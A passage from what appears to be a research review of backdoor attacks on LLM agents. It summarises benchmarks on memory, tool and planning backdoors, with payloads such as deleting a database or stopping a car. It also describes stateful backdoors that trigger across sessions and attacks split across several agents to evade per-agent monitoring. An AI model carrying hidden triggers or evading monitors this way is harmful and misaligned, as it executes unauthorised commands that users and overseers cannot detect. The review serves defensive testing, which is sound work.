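*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest agent benchmark among these sources. It covers question answering, programming, web use and driving, and includes seven attacks on an agent's planning, memory or tools. The payloads include deleting a database and stopping a car suddenly. Memory attacks were often the most successful. For agents based on GPT models, they worked 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for tool attacks and 44% for planning attacks.

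The benchmark also shows that task success is a poor test of safety. In one programming experiment, an attack on memory succeeded 88.3% of the time, yet the agent scored 75.9% on its assigned tasks, close to the 78.5% it scored without an attack. Feng and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by looking for unusually probable words, but this gave only a weak and inconsistent signal, perhaps because the harmful steps were mixed with ordinary plans and tool results.

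BackdoorAgent is mainly a benchmark of attacks, and it inserts them into the parts around the language model, so it cannot measure how well a detector finds backdoors in the model's weights. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make agents call tools secretly, notes that much agent security research keeps the weights fixed. A test suite for agents needs attacks on both the weights and the surrounding parts, since either can produce the same unauthorised command.

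The test suite also has to follow an agent for longer than one task. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that save their progress in an agent's memory and continue in later sessions after a single trigger. For example, an agent might record a trigger on Monday and carry out the payload on Thursday, once it has access to a payment system. A tester who clears the memory after every task would never see the payload.

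Teams of agents create a similar problem. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) discusses an attack that divides a harmful program among several agents, so that none of them holds all of it. A separate step assembles and runs the program after the agents finish. Testers may find nothing wrong if they check each agent's messages separately, so they need a record of the whole run and of what happens to its output.

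An agent suite also needs clean controls. Clean agents can download the wrong file or call an unnecessary tool, and a monitor that flags every such mistake would soon overwhelm its users with false alarms. The suite should therefore include long, error-prone runs by clean agents with the same tools, permissions and stored memories as the backdoored ones.
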